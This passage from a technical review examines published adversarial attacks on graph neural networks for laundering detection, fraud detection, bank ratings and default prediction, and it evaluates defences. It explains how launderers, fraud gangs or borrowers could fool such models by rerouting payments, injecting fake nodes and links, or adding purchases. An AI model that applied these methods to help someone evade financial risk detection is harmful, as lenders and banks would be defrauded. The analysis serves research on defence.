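The attacker knew the model's weights, the whole graph and the correct labels, and could reroute any payment. Rerouting 10% of the payments lowered the average PR-AUC over the 11 patterns (macro PR-AUC) from 99% to 80%. Each result is an average over nine runs, with three runs of the attack on each of three trained models.

The attack cut PR-AUC for loops of five and six from nearly 100% to below 60%, but PR-AUC fell much less for scatter-gather and biclique. The attack could hardly affect two of the patterns, the number of outgoing payments and the number of different recipients, because the senders stayed the same. Assuming these two lost nothing, the other nine lost about 23 points on average. For almost every pattern, the attack did more damage than sending the same number of payments to random accounts.

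Some of this loss may come from counting correct answers as wrong. The attack compares the model's answers for the altered graph with the labels of the original one, and Heijmans and colleagues do not mention recalculating the labels. If rerouting breaks the only loop of five that an account belongs to, the correct answer changes to "no loop of five", but the test would still count that answer as wrong. Part of the attack's advantage over random rerouting could therefore come from being better at breaking the patterns.

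The researchers also tried adversarial training, generating a new attack at each training step. These models kept a macro PR-AUC of about 88% when an attack rerouted 10% of the payments, and stayed near 99% without an attack. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference. Models trained against changes to 0.5% of the payments scored 87.6%, and those trained against changes to 10% scored 87.8%. Leaving out the penalty for loops, both in training and in testing, raised the scores slightly, to between 88.1% and 88.9%.

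Adversarial training thus recovered about 8 of the 19 points lost. Heijmans and colleagues write in their discussion of the work's impact that the training recovers the lost accuracy, which overstates the result of this experiment. The thesis contains only this first experiment and reports the same rounded figures, so it does not independently confirm the result.

### A test with simulated laundering

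The second experiment is closer to a bank's problem because the model must classify each payment as legal or illicit. Its data come from a generator that IBM researchers describe in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023). The generator simulates the behaviour of individual people and companies, and its designers calibrated it to match real transactions as closely as possible. An important advantage of simulated data is that the labels are complete. In real bank data, much of the laundering goes undetected, so a model that finds it may appear wrong.

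The main tests used two graphs. Small HI has 515,088 accounts and 5.1 million payments, of which 0.102% are illicit. Small LI has 705,907 accounts and 6.9 million payments, of which 0.051% are illicit. Heijmans and colleagues split the payments by date, trained Multi-GIN on the earlier ones and tested it on the latest 17%.

In this experiment, the attacker could reroute only illicit payments, and only to "criminal accounts", meaning accounts that sent or received at least one illicit payment. Amounts, dates and senders stayed the same. A rerouted payment was still illicit, so this experiment does not have the first one's problem with changed labels. The researchers did not use the penalty for loops.

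When the attacker rerouted up to 5% of the illicit payments, PR-AUC fell by less than 5% on both graphs. It fell by as much as a fifth when the attacker rerouted more, up to 50%. These losses are relative, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would be a loss of a fifth. The test period had 1,611 illicit payments in Small HI and 802 in Small LI, so 5% was about 81 and 40 payments respectively, and 50% was about 806 and 401.

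Randomly rerouting payments between criminal accounts did much less damage, so a launderer who did only this would have gained little, at least against this model.

The result also depended on the detector. The researchers repeated the attack on Multi-PNA. In another test, on these two graphs and two larger ones, they let the attacker reroute any payment to any account. The table shows approximate losses in PR-AUC at the largest budgets tested.

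| Attacker and model | Payments moved | Planned attack | Random rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderer, Multi-GIN | 50% of illicit payments | up to 20% | much smaller |
| Launderer, Multi-PNA, Small HI | 50% of illicit payments | 3% | 2% |
| Launderer, Multi-PNA, Small LI | 50% of illicit payments | 24% | 4% |
| Unrestricted attacker, four graphs | 10% of all payments | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

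The last row is much less alarming than it looks. In Small HI, 10% of all payments in the test period is roughly 86,000, more than 50 times the number of illicit payments. Most of those 86,000 belong to ordinary customers, whose payments a launderer cannot redirect. On the two larger graphs, random rerouting did nearly as much damage as the planned attack, which means much of the loss came from scrambling the data.

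Adversarial training worked better against the restricted attacker. Heijmans and colleagues trained Multi-GIN further on graphs in which an attack had rerouted 20% of the illicit payments. Even when the attacker then rerouted 50%, the loss was only about as large as that from random rerouting on the original model. Training against a 10% attack gave weaker protection on Small HI. PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and rose slightly for the models trained at 20%.

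Defending against the unrestricted attacker caused a larger drop in PR-AUC when there was no attack, of 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four graphs, the defended model performed worse than the original until the attacker moved more than 2% of all payments.

These results come from attacking one trained model three times for each graph and type of training. The reported spread therefore shows how much the attack varied, but not whether a second model trained on the same data would have been equally vulnerable. The differences between Small HI and Small LI could partly come from the particular models trained on them.

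Even the restricted attacker was unrealistically well informed. He knew the model's weights and every payment in the test period, including other people's, though a real launderer has to choose a recipient before many of those payments happen. The test also treated all the launderers in the data as one attacker who could use any criminal account, but real gangs are unlikely to cooperate so closely. However, the attacker could not change amounts or dates or open new accounts. Heijmans and colleagues suggest testing such changes together with rerouting.

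### A gang that adds new nodes

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) studied a group of fraudsters who add nodes to make all their existing nodes look honest. The paper's attack program, MonTi, trains a substitute detector on the whole graph and some of the labels, without access to the real detector's weights.

MonTi first chooses up to 128 existing nodes near the gang that might help carry the false information. It then feeds the gang's nodes, the chosen nodes and the planned new nodes into a transformer, a neural network that computes a description of each item, taking all the others into account. The new nodes start as random numbers, and the transformer's output determines their data and links.

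Each new node's data must lie within the range found in the original graph. To choose the links, MonTi compares the description of each new node with those of the gang members, the helpers and the other new nodes, and scores similar pairs higher. Every new node gets at least one link to a gang member, and the remaining links go to the pairs with the highest scores. With three new nodes and nine links, for example, three links go to gang members and the other six could all belong to the same new node.

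MonTi generates a node's links and data together because the best choice of each may depend on the other, whereas TDGIA chooses the links before the data.

MonTi learns to do this by reducing the following loss on the substitute detector:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max\big(s_{t,\text{fraud}} - s_{t,\text{honest}},\ 0\big)$$

$T$ is the set of gang members, and the two $s$ values are the detector's scores for the two possible labels. A member's term becomes zero once the detector classifies that member as honest, so the attack can concentrate on the members the detector still classifies as fraudsters.

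### Fake news, false reviews and insurance claims

Choi and colleagues tested attacks by gangs on three graphs. The nodes in GossipCop-S are 16,488 news articles, and a gang is a set of fake articles tweeted by the same user. YelpChi has 45,900 reviews, and its gangs are fake reviews by one user or fake reviews of one product in the same month. LifeIns has 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, whose experts helped to define the gangs. None of the three is a graph of payments. The researchers also tested attacks with one target at a time on two other graphs, a network of Amazon products and the PubMed citation graph.

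The detectors included three ordinary GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) and three models designed for fraud. Two of the fraud models, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, select the neighbours that seem most relevant, because fraudsters often connect to honest nodes as camouflage. The third, GAGA, groups neighbours by their known labels and puts unlabelled ones in a separate group. Nodes added by an attacker end up in that separate group, which limits their influence.

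The table shows the percentage of gang members that each fraud detector labelled honest before and after MonTi's attacks. MonTi used a GCN to plan the attacks.

| Graph | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| YelpChi | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| LifeIns | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

PC-GNN missed more than half of the gang members on two of the graphs even before the attack, so its results after the attack partly reflect a weak detector. On GossipCop-S, GAGA was much more accurate than PC-GNN before the attack (ROC AUC of 0.957 compared with 0.779), and it also resisted the attack better. On LifeIns, the attack had little effect on CARE-GNN and PC-GNN. Choi and colleagues point out that the attributes in this graph are discrete, which gives an attacker less freedom in designing new nodes.

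Ordinary GNNs were often easier to fool. When the substitute model was the same type as the real detector, the share of LifeIns gang members labelled honest rose from 27.7% to 99.5% for GCN, from 16.8% to 100% for GAT and from 13.7% to 61.0% for GraphSAGE.

A closer substitute did not always make the attack stronger. On YelpChi, MonTi got 55.6% of gang members past CARE-GNN with a GCN as the substitute, but only 31.9% with another CARE-GNN. This may be because CARE-GNN's selection of neighbours makes it harder to plan an attack on, even though the finished attack still works against it. A lender who tested a model only with attacks planned on the same type of model could miss this weakness.

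MonTi was more successful than the four earlier attacks in 25 of 27 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 21 of them. Some of the earlier attacks ran out of memory or did not finish within five days, so MonTi had fewer attacks to outperform in a few of the 25.

### How much did the gang have to add?

The attack added many nodes and links relative to the size of the gangs. In GossipCop-S, where gangs in the test set had about 12 members, it added an average of 52 nodes and about 2,356 links per gang. In LifeIns, it added an average of about 19 nodes and 130 links for gangs of five or six. If the nodes were bank clients, an attack like the one on LifeIns would require five or six borrowers to open about 19 new accounts.

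Larger gangs benefited more from the attack. In GossipCop-S, Choi and colleagues measured a gang's size as the number of its members plus all their direct neighbours. The share of members that GAGA labelled honest rose from 28.7% to 56.1% for gangs with a size above 1,000, and from 16.4% to 28.0% for gangs with a size of 10 or less. Larger gangs also had larger budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

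For the small gangs, the study's budget formula allows only one new node with at most nine links. In the tests with a single target, the attack added one node with one link, which raised a GCN's error rate from 20.3% to 96.4% on the product network and from 24.3% to 85.3% on PubMed. A new node with random data and a random link raised the error rates only to about 25%.

The choice of data often mattered more than the choice of links. In GossipCop-S, the full attack got 43.7% of gang members past GAGA in this set of runs. When Choi and colleagues chose the links at random but kept MonTi's data, the figure was still 39.3%. When they instead gave the new nodes the data of randomly chosen existing articles, it fell to 25.7%, not far above the 21.7% without an attack. With this random data, CARE-GNN still labelled 78.2% of gang members honest.

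The attack changed error rates for nodes outside the gangs by less than 0.1 percentage points on all three graphs. A company that monitored only its detector's overall accuracy could therefore miss such an attack, particularly if the gang was small.

Choi and colleagues did not test any defence added to these detectors. They suggest extending existing defences to look for signs of collusion around a group of nodes, and trying adversarial training.

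### From launderers and fraudsters to borrowers

The attackers in both studies want a model to assign them less risk, as a borrower would, so the search methods could be adapted to default models if the researcher changes what the attacker may do. A bank's transfer graph also has many payments between the same two clients. EWS-GCN combines these payments into one description per pair of clients, so rerouting a single payment would change the sender's links to both the old and the new recipient.

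A launderer wants to hide payments he would make anyway, and rerouting suits him because it keeps their number and amounts the same. A borrower usually has no such payments to hide and would more naturally add links to reliable people, but Heijmans and colleagues did not test added payments. Their percentages also measure how moving dozens or hundreds of payments affects the ranking of all payments, so they do not show how much one client could change his own score with three transfers.

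MonTi is closer to an attack by a broker or a ring of borrowers, and its results measure how many members of a group benefit. But the attacker can largely design the data of the new nodes, while a new bank client needs a real payment history. The version with data copied from existing nodes is a better model of a ring that recruits ordinary clients, though still generous to the attacker. That version worked well against two of the three fraud detectors and poorly against GAGA. A lender could try grouping neighbours much as GAGA does, into those who have repaid loans, those who have defaulted and those whose behaviour is still unknown. Neither study tested this on loans.

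Fraud detectors such as CARE-GNN and GAGA also allow for fraudsters who surround themselves with honest nodes. Default models often rely instead on risky clients having risky neighbours. The results for ordinary GNNs may therefore be more relevant to many default models than the results for these detectors.

Default is also a future event, whereas a payment is already illicit when the detector examines it, and sending it to a different criminal account does not make it legal. When a lender scores an applicant, nobody knows whether he will repay, and a new link might affect the outcome. Even a false link can affect it, since a fee paid to a broker leaves the borrower with less money for repayments. A researcher who simulates false links but keeps the original default labels ignores such effects.

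The delay also gives lenders an advantage over banks that look for laundering. If false links help risky borrowers get loans, many of those loans will default within months, and the lender can compare the defaults with the model's predictions. A bank may never learn that its model missed a launderer.

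## What is known about attacks on credit rating and default models?

No published study appears to have changed real links between a lender's clients and measured the effect on their predicted risk of default. The closest study adds false loans to a network of banks, but the model it attacks predicts credit ratings, and the study infers the genuine loans from balance sheets. Another study attacks GNNs that predict default, but it changes the borrowers' own data rather than the links between them. Two more attack default models that use a client's transactions and no graph.

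### False loans between banks

Liu, Cheng and Jiang (2023) predict banks' ratings for the following year from their accounts and their loans to one another in *Preventing Attacks in Interbank Credit Rating with Selective-aware Graph Neural Network*. The data cover 2011 to 2020, with 14,272 records a year. Each record includes the bank's assets and liabilities, and measures such as its share of impaired loans.

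A bank could try to improve its rating by misstating its accounts, which is a feature attack, or by declaring a false loan to a highly rated bank, which is a structural attack. Liu, Cheng and Jiang write that some banks have reportedly done both. They cite Dittrich (2007) and Becker and Milbourn (2011), but the titles of both works refer to competition in the rating industry, not false loans. The claim that banks invent loans to improve their ratings remains unconfirmed.

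The simulated attack selects banks at random and moves their figures towards those of better-rated banks. It also gives randomly selected banks false links. The paper describes these links as leading to higher-rated banks in one passage and to banks with the same rating in another, which would probably be a much weaker attack. This is a poisoning attack because the false data are in the graph used for training.

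### How SA-GNN tries to ignore the false data

The study's own model, SA-GNN, combines random removal of banks with two penalties. Twice per training step, the program removes each bank with probability $p$, independently of the others, by replacing its data with zeros. It makes predictions from both versions and keeps the selection of removed banks that gives the smaller error. It then merges this selection with those from earlier steps and tries the merged selection too. The idea is that ratings should be easier to predict without the attacked banks, so the saved selections should gradually single them out.

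Random guessing has little chance of finding exactly those banks. If there are $n$ banks and a share $a$ of them is under attack, Liu, Cheng and Jiang give the probability that one selection matches the attack as

$$\binom{n}{an}\,p^{an}(1-p)^{(1-a)n}$$

But this is the probability of removing the right number of banks. Omitting the first factor gives the probability of removing exactly the right banks. With 20 banks, four of them attacked, and $p=0.2$, the probability of removing any four banks is about 22%, while the probability of removing exactly the four attacked banks is about 1 in 22,000. The program makes only 2,000 random selections in its 1,000 training steps, and the real graph has thousands of banks. Liu, Cheng and Jiang accept that a match is very difficult in a large dataset, which is why they merge the saved selections.

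The penalty for dissimilar ratings is

$$L_S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if banks $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the rating as a number. If the grades A to D become 1 to 4, a loan between an A bank and a B bank adds 1 to the penalty, and a loan between an A bank and a D bank adds 9. Linked banks usually have the same rating or differ by one grade, so a false loan to a much better bank is expensive. However, if the ratings are the known ones and the links stay fixed, $L_S$ is a constant that training can't reduce. It can influence the model only through predicted ratings or changing links, and the paper does not make clear which it uses.

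The other penalty, $F_S$, compares each bank's data with the average for its rating. As printed, its formula adds up the differences without squaring them or taking absolute values, so positive and negative differences would cancel out. Presumably the program uses their size. The complete loss is

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.2\,F_S + 0.1\,L_S$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction error.

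### How much accuracy SA-GNN keeps

The table shows the percentage of ratings predicted correctly without an attack and at an attack rate of 25%, averaged over ten runs.

| Year | GCN | SA-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49.62 → 43.59 | 56.07 → 51.93 |
| 2017 | 51.06 → 47.98 | 52.73 → 51.05 |
| 2018 | 47.16 → 43.61 | 49.59 → 46.23 |
| 2019 | 55.21 → 49.98 | 62.41 → 58.76 |

SA-GNN lost less accuracy than the GCN every year, though in 2018 the difference was only 0.2 points. It was also more accurate than two older defences, Pro-GNN and RGCN, at every attack rate tested.

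Less than half of SA-GNN's lead over the GCN in 2019 came from the defences. At an attack rate of 20%, SA-GNN was 60.07% accurate and the GCN 49.89%. When Liu, Cheng and Jiang took out both the random removal and the penalties, SA-GNN was still 58.93% accurate. The defences therefore account for about 1.1 points of a 10.2-point lead, and the reported variation between runs was about 0.7 points. The rest of the lead probably comes from the architecture, which adds an attention layer to ordinary graph convolutions. In 2017, the defences account for a larger share, about 1.5 points of a 4.1-point lead.

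Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of this kind of attack. A dishonest bank wants a higher rating, but accuracy also falls when the model underrates an honest bank. The study does not report how many attacked banks received higher ratings. It applies the false accounts and false loans together, so its results don't show how much damage each caused.

### Loans inferred from balance sheets

Banks usually publish how much they lend to other banks in total, but not to which ones. Liu, Cheng and Jiang therefore estimate the loans with the minimum density method, which looks for the smallest number of loans that fits every bank's totals:

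$$\min_Z \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[Z_{ij}>0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j Z_{ij} = \ell_i, \quad \sum_i Z_{ij} = b_j$$

$Z_{ij}$ is the amount that bank $i$ lends to bank $j$, $\ell_i$ is the total that bank $i$ lends, and $b_j$ is the total that bank $j$ borrows.

A bank can't simply add a link to such a graph. Suppose that North Bank lends 10 and South Bank lends 5, while East Bank borrows 10 and West Bank borrows 5. The method finds two loans, one from North to East and one from South to West. If South and West now report a false loan of 5 between them, all four totals become 10. Two loans are still enough to fit the totals, but they could be either the original pairs or North to West and South to East. The false loan could therefore link West to North, even though West has claimed no dealings with North. If South alone reported the false loan, total lending would exceed total borrowing,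 and no set of loans would fit.

The simulation skips this step and inserts false links directly into the finished graph. It models an agency that has a register of individual loans better than it models the system in the study.

### Random attacks and an unknown attack rate

The simulated banks also don't plan their changes. A planned attack would probably do more damage, as Metattack did, and Liu, Cheng and Jiang did not test an adaptive attack. A bank that knew about the penalty on ratings could choose partners rated just one grade above itself, because each such link adds only 1 to the penalty.

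The best removal probability, $p$, depends on how many banks cheat. In tests with an attack rate of 20%, the best $p$ was about half that rate, and removing too many banks was especially harmful. A rating agency would have to set $p$ without knowing the attack rate. Random removal may work like dropout, a common training method that deletes data at random so that a model does not rely too heavily on any one part of it. If it worked by finding the attacked banks, the best $p$ would be expected to equal the attack rate, because the removed banks are then most likely to match the attacked ones exactly.

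The study is reasonable evidence that random false data can lower a rating model's accuracy by several points, but much weaker evidence about what a bank could gain from a false loan.

### Default prediction with computed neighbours

In *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction*, Papalamprou and Terzis (2026) attack GNNs that predict default itself. They compare GraphSAGE with GAT, which weights neighbours by attention. Their graph links each borrower to the $k$ borrowers with the most similar financial and demographic data, so the links represent computed similarity, as described earlier, rather than dealings between people.

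The attacks change the borrowers' data. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

Here $x$ is the borrower's data and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each number. The other attack applies projected gradient descent, described earlier for links, to the same data. In their standard form, both methods can change any number, including the borrower's age, which is hard to falsify.

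GAT kept a larger share of its predictive power under attack than GraphSAGE did. Adversarial training made the models more stable without reducing their performance on unaltered data. After tuning and adversarial training, the GNNs outperformed logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting.

How much we can learn about links from this result depends on whether the test recalculates the neighbours after an attack. Suppose Ivan earns 30,000 and his neighbours are the two borrowers with the closest incomes. Four others earn 28,000, 31,000, 36,000 and 38,000, with risk signals of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. His neighbours' signals average 0.6, so the invented lender from earlier gives him a 60% chance of default. If he claims to earn 35,000, his neighbours become the two highest earners, their average signal is 0.15 and his predicted chance of default falls to about 20%. If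 the test kept the old links, the average would stay at 0.6, and the false income could affect only the part of the score that depends on his own data.

A gradient attack may miss this weakness even if the test recalculates the neighbours, because Ivan would keep the same neighbours if he claimed an income of 30,001. An attack designed for this kind of graph would have to look for the incomes at which the neighbours change.

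Adversarial training against feature attacks could still help a lender that computes links from clients' records. For a lender that uses transfers or guarantees as links, the study is evidence about false data in clients' records, but not about false links.

### A few extra purchases

Some default models use only the sequence of a client's own transactions, without a graph. Their weaknesses could also matter for graph models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked networks including the GRU, which the graph model EWS-GCN uses to encode purchases and transfers.

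Only one of the paper's four datasets concerns default. It covers 332,216 clients, and each transaction has an amount, a time and a category, such as pharmacy or cash machine. The paper gives an average of 268 transactions per client, but its totals imply only about nine, so it is unclear what share of a client's history the attacks changed.

For the black-box tests, Fursov and colleagues trained the real model on 65% of the data and gave the attacker a substitute trained on the other 35%. Some of the attacks replace past transactions, which a client can't do, but others add new transactions to the end of the sequence, which a client can do by making purchases.

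The gradient attack takes the list of numbers that the model uses to represent a category and shifts it in the direction that increases the substitute model's error. It then picks the real category whose list is closest to the result. Another attack uses a language model, trained on sequences of purchases instead of words, to suggest plausible transactions. It generates many versions of a client's history and keeps the one that most misleads the substitute model.

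The table shows how often each attack changed a GRU's prediction on the default data.

| Attack | Average number of changes | Attacker has a substitute | Attacker has the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, adding purchases | 6 | 56% | 86% |
| Language model, adding purchases | 6 | 27% | 20% |
| Gradient, replacing purchases | 8.4 | 33% | 98% |
| Language model, replacing purchases | 5.7 | 22% | 21% |

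These percentages are one minus the paper's "adversarial accuracy". The paper describes this measure as the share of clients classified correctly after the attack, but its formula gives the share whose prediction did not change. The other figures in its tables match the formula.

The abstract claims that a couple of transactions can fool a model. This fits the datasets on clients' ages better than the default data, where the attacks that added purchases used six transactions. The changed predictions in the table also include safe clients who look risky after the attack. If most clients in the data repaid, as is usual, these clients probably account for many of the changes.

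The attack was also weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong type of model. When the substitute was a convolutional network and the real model was an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, adding six purchases with the gradient attack changed 36% of predictions.

### Would the purchases look normal?

Fursov and colleagues tested spending limits on an attack for only one model, which predicts a client's age group. Adding one purchase of at most 300 units of currency changed 91% of predictions. With higher limits, up to 100,000, one purchase changed between 80% and 99%. The purchase's category mattered far more than its amount, so a limit on spending would not have stopped this attack. It is uncertain whether the amount would also matter so little in a default model.

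On the same age data, the gradient attack added purchases from a small set of categories, most of them new to the client's history, which makes the attack easier to detect. On the default data, a detector distinguished histories with such additions from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 98.8% when the language model suggested the additions, but only 42.2%, worse than guessing, when the language model replaced existing purchases.

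The detector's data had equal numbers of genuine and altered histories, which a lender's data would not. Suppose one client in 1,000 manipulates his history and the detector misclassifies 1.2% of both honest and dishonest clients. It would then flag about 12 honest clients for each dishonest one. The detector was also trained on examples of the attack it had to find, so it could be less accurate against a new one.

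In the dataset on clients who leave the bank, longer histories were harder to attack. When a model takes a plain average over a client's links, a false link also has less effect on a client who already has many. Both results suggest testing a default model separately on clients with short histories or few links.

### A competition between attackers and defenders

Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, invited teams to attack and defend default models on a new set of real bank data. About 4% of the clients had defaulted, and the model used 300 transactions for each client. The organisers' GRU, trained on 50,000 clients, reached a ROC AUC of about 0.70.

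An attacker could change up to ten transactions per client, about 3% of the sequence. Each amount had to fall within a range slightly narrower than the one found in the data for its category, because banks often have systems that detect and ignore fake transactions. This tests plausibility more explicitly than most graph attacks do, but it checks each transaction separately, so ten purchases could look normal individually and still be unusual as a group. The rules also let teams replace old transactions.

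In the first phase, 58 participants attacked the organisers' model with full knowledge of it. The best attack made the ten changes one at a time, trying up to 10,000 candidates for each and building the next change on the best 100. After about two weeks of the competition, the best attacks had reduced the ROC AUC to about 0.25, so the model ranked a defaulter as safer than a non-defaulter about three times out of four.

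In the second phase, the teams attacked one another's defended models without seeing them. ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average. Zaytsev and colleagues then compared some of the leading methods in more detail. The table gives the ROC AUC of four models.

| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack planned on the GRU | Attack planned on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
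| GRU, average of nine random samples of the history | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Several boosted models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

The filter is a separate classifier that deletes transactions that look altered. It was trained on some of the competition's attacks, so the results don't show how well it would stop an attacker who tries to get past it. Encouragingly, the filter did not reduce accuracy on clean data.

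An attack planned on one type of model did hardly more damage to the other type than random changes. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence. However, in experiments by Fursov and colleagues, secrecy protected a GRU much less when the attacker's substitute model was also a GRU. A lender that relies on secrecy must therefore also hide the type of model, which is harder if it uses a standard design.

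The teams in the competition could alter every client's history, and they gained by making good payers look risky as well as by making defaulters look safe. The fall to 0.25 therefore shows how fragile the ranking is when all of the data are open to attack, not what dishonest borrowers could achieve by manipulating a few applications, which is a much smaller threat.

Boosted trees performed worse without any of the data an attacker could change. Their ROC AUC was 0.688 on one half of the test data and 0.631 on the other, compared with 0.742 and 0.728 for the trees that used all the data. In the American study of credit card records, by contrast, dropping authorised-user accounts hardly affected overall accuracy. How much worse a lender's predictions get when it ignores data that clients can falsify depends on how much else it knows about them.

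Neither transaction study includes links between clients. A few extra transfers at the end of a sequence might change how EWS-GCN encodes a link, and so how much weight it gives that neighbour, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### The missing experiment

Research on graph attacks has discussed faking links to get credit from early on. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, introduce their work with the example of a criminal who connects to other people on Facebook or LinkedIn to mislead a credit model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes fraudsters who fake connections with customers who have high credit scores.

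In their financial experiment, Dai and colleagues attacked a graph convolutional network that classified transactions as normal or abnormal, rather than one that predicted default. The graph covered one day of transactions on an e-commerce platform and had about 2.4 million nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8.1 million links. The attacker could delete one link within two steps of the target but could not add any.

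Deleting a random link reduced accuracy from 88.67% to 87.44%, and trying every permitted deletion to find the most damaging one reduced it to 85.22%. An attack that learned only from the model's predicted labels reduced it to 85.43%. The test set had 812 cases, so the most damaging deletions caused only about 28 more wrong predictions. On Cora, a citation graph, the best single deletion reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points, so predictions on the financial graph were less sensitive to losing a link. The experiment did not test the effect of adding a link to a person with good credit.

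The gap exists even though suitable models are available. EWS-GCN uses transfers, DefaultGNN uses invoices, and the model in *Financial Default Prediction via Motif-preserving Graph Neural Network with Curriculum Learning* (2024) predicts default from friendships, trade and transfers between a platform's users. A likely reason is that the lenders and platforms that own such data rarely share them, and may not want to publish a weakness in their own scores.

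Without the experiment, nobody can reliably estimate how many false transfers, invoices or contacts would get a typical applicant approved. Results from citation graphs could overstate how well these attacks work, because a default model often has much more data about the client himself. They could also understate it for an applicant with a short record and two neighbours.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the lender uses the GNN's output. In the Korean approval simulation, Kim and colleagues used logistic regression to combine DefaultGNN's prediction with the rating agency's existing score. A false invoice that changed DefaultGNN's prediction would therefore change the approval decision only if it also moved the combined score past the threshold, so testing an attack on the GNN alone could overstate the danger.

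The money-laundering study by Heijmans and colleagues limits the attacker to payments he controls, and a similar limit would suit a loan applicant who can add only his own transfers. Researchers could already run part of such an experiment on DGraph, for which Huang and colleagues have published emergency contacts and labels that approximate default. A researcher could add one, two or five contacts to individual users and record how much each score changes.

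## Which defences reduce the effect of false links?

A lender can delete suspicious links, give them less weight, combine neighbours in a way that discounts outliers, or train the model on graphs that an attack has altered. Researchers have published dozens of such defences, mostly for citation graphs. Many work well, but much less so when the attacker knows about them.

### Deleting links between unlike clients

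Where similar nodes normally connect, attacks tend to add links between dissimilar ones. In 2019, Huijun Wu, Chen Wang and colleagues therefore proposed deleting such links before a GCN uses the graph. Their defence, Jaccard-GCN, describes each node by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. For nodes $u$ and $v$, it divides the number of facts true of both by the number true of at least one:

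$$J_{uv} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sum_i (u_i + v_i - u_i v_i)}$$

If $J_{uv}$ is no higher than a chosen threshold, the program deletes the link.

Suppose a lender sets the threshold at 0.2. Vera is a student, rents her flat and lives in Leeds. Her mother is retired, owns her home, has savings and lives in Leeds. The two women share only one of these six facts, so $J$ is about 0.17 and the program deletes their link, although Vera's mother may well help her with a debt. A stranger who is also a student, rents in Leeds and has savings shares three of four facts with Vera. $J$ is 0.75, so a link that Vera buys from this stranger stays in the graph.

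Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Perseus* that filters often can't distinguish false links from real ones and so discard valuable data. Their method first trains a GNN on the links that fit best with the rest of the graph, then gradually adds the others. This keeps real links that a filter might delete, but the graph also includes any false links again by the end of training.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns

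SVD-GCN uses the whole pattern of links instead of the clients' data. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the table of links $A$ into simple patterns, and SVD-GCN keeps the $r$ strongest:

$$A \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each $\sigma_k$ is the strength of a pattern, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ describe which clients belong to it. The method assumes that real links form a few large patterns and that false ones don't fit them.

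For example, a graph might have two groups of three clients, with each client linked to themselves and to everyone else in their group, and one false link between the groups. If SVD-GCN keeps only the two strongest patterns ($r=2$), the false link's strength drops from 1 to about 0.56, while the real links stay close to 1. With two groups of ten, the false link's strength drops to about 0.19. But if that larger graph also contained a married couple linked to no other clients, SVD-GCN would delete the link between them completely, because it belongs to neither of the two strongest patterns.

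Pro-GNN adjusts the links while it trains the model. It starts with a copy $S$ of the table $A$ and looks for the model weights $\theta$ and link strengths $S$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X)\big) + \beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

with two further penalties that favour few links and few patterns. The $\beta_1$ term keeps $S$ close to the original graph, and the $\beta_2$ term makes links between unlike clients expensive. If each client has one risk signal, and we ignore the degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$, a full-strength link between clients with signals 0.9 and 0.1 adds $0.64\beta_2$. A link between 0.6 and 0.5 adds only $0.01\beta_2$. Pro-GNN can weaken a link without removing it, but it has the same difficulty as Jaccard-GCN with real ties between unlike people. It also has to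 decompose the full table again and again, so it is slow.

### A defence for insurance claims and online reviewers

Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* (2024), developed a related defence for financial fraud. They argue that methods such as SVD-GCN lose too much detail by throwing patterns away. Their model, GLSGNN, keeps all the patterns and treats the three parts of the decomposition as numbers to learn. At training step $t$, the table of links is

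$$A^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(U^{(t)}\Sigma^{(t)}V^{(t)\top}\big)$$

A two-layer GAT uses this table to classify each node as fraudulent or normal. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \alpha\|A^{(t)}\|_F + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}A^{(t)}_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 + \gamma\|A^{(t)}-A^{(0)}\|_F$$

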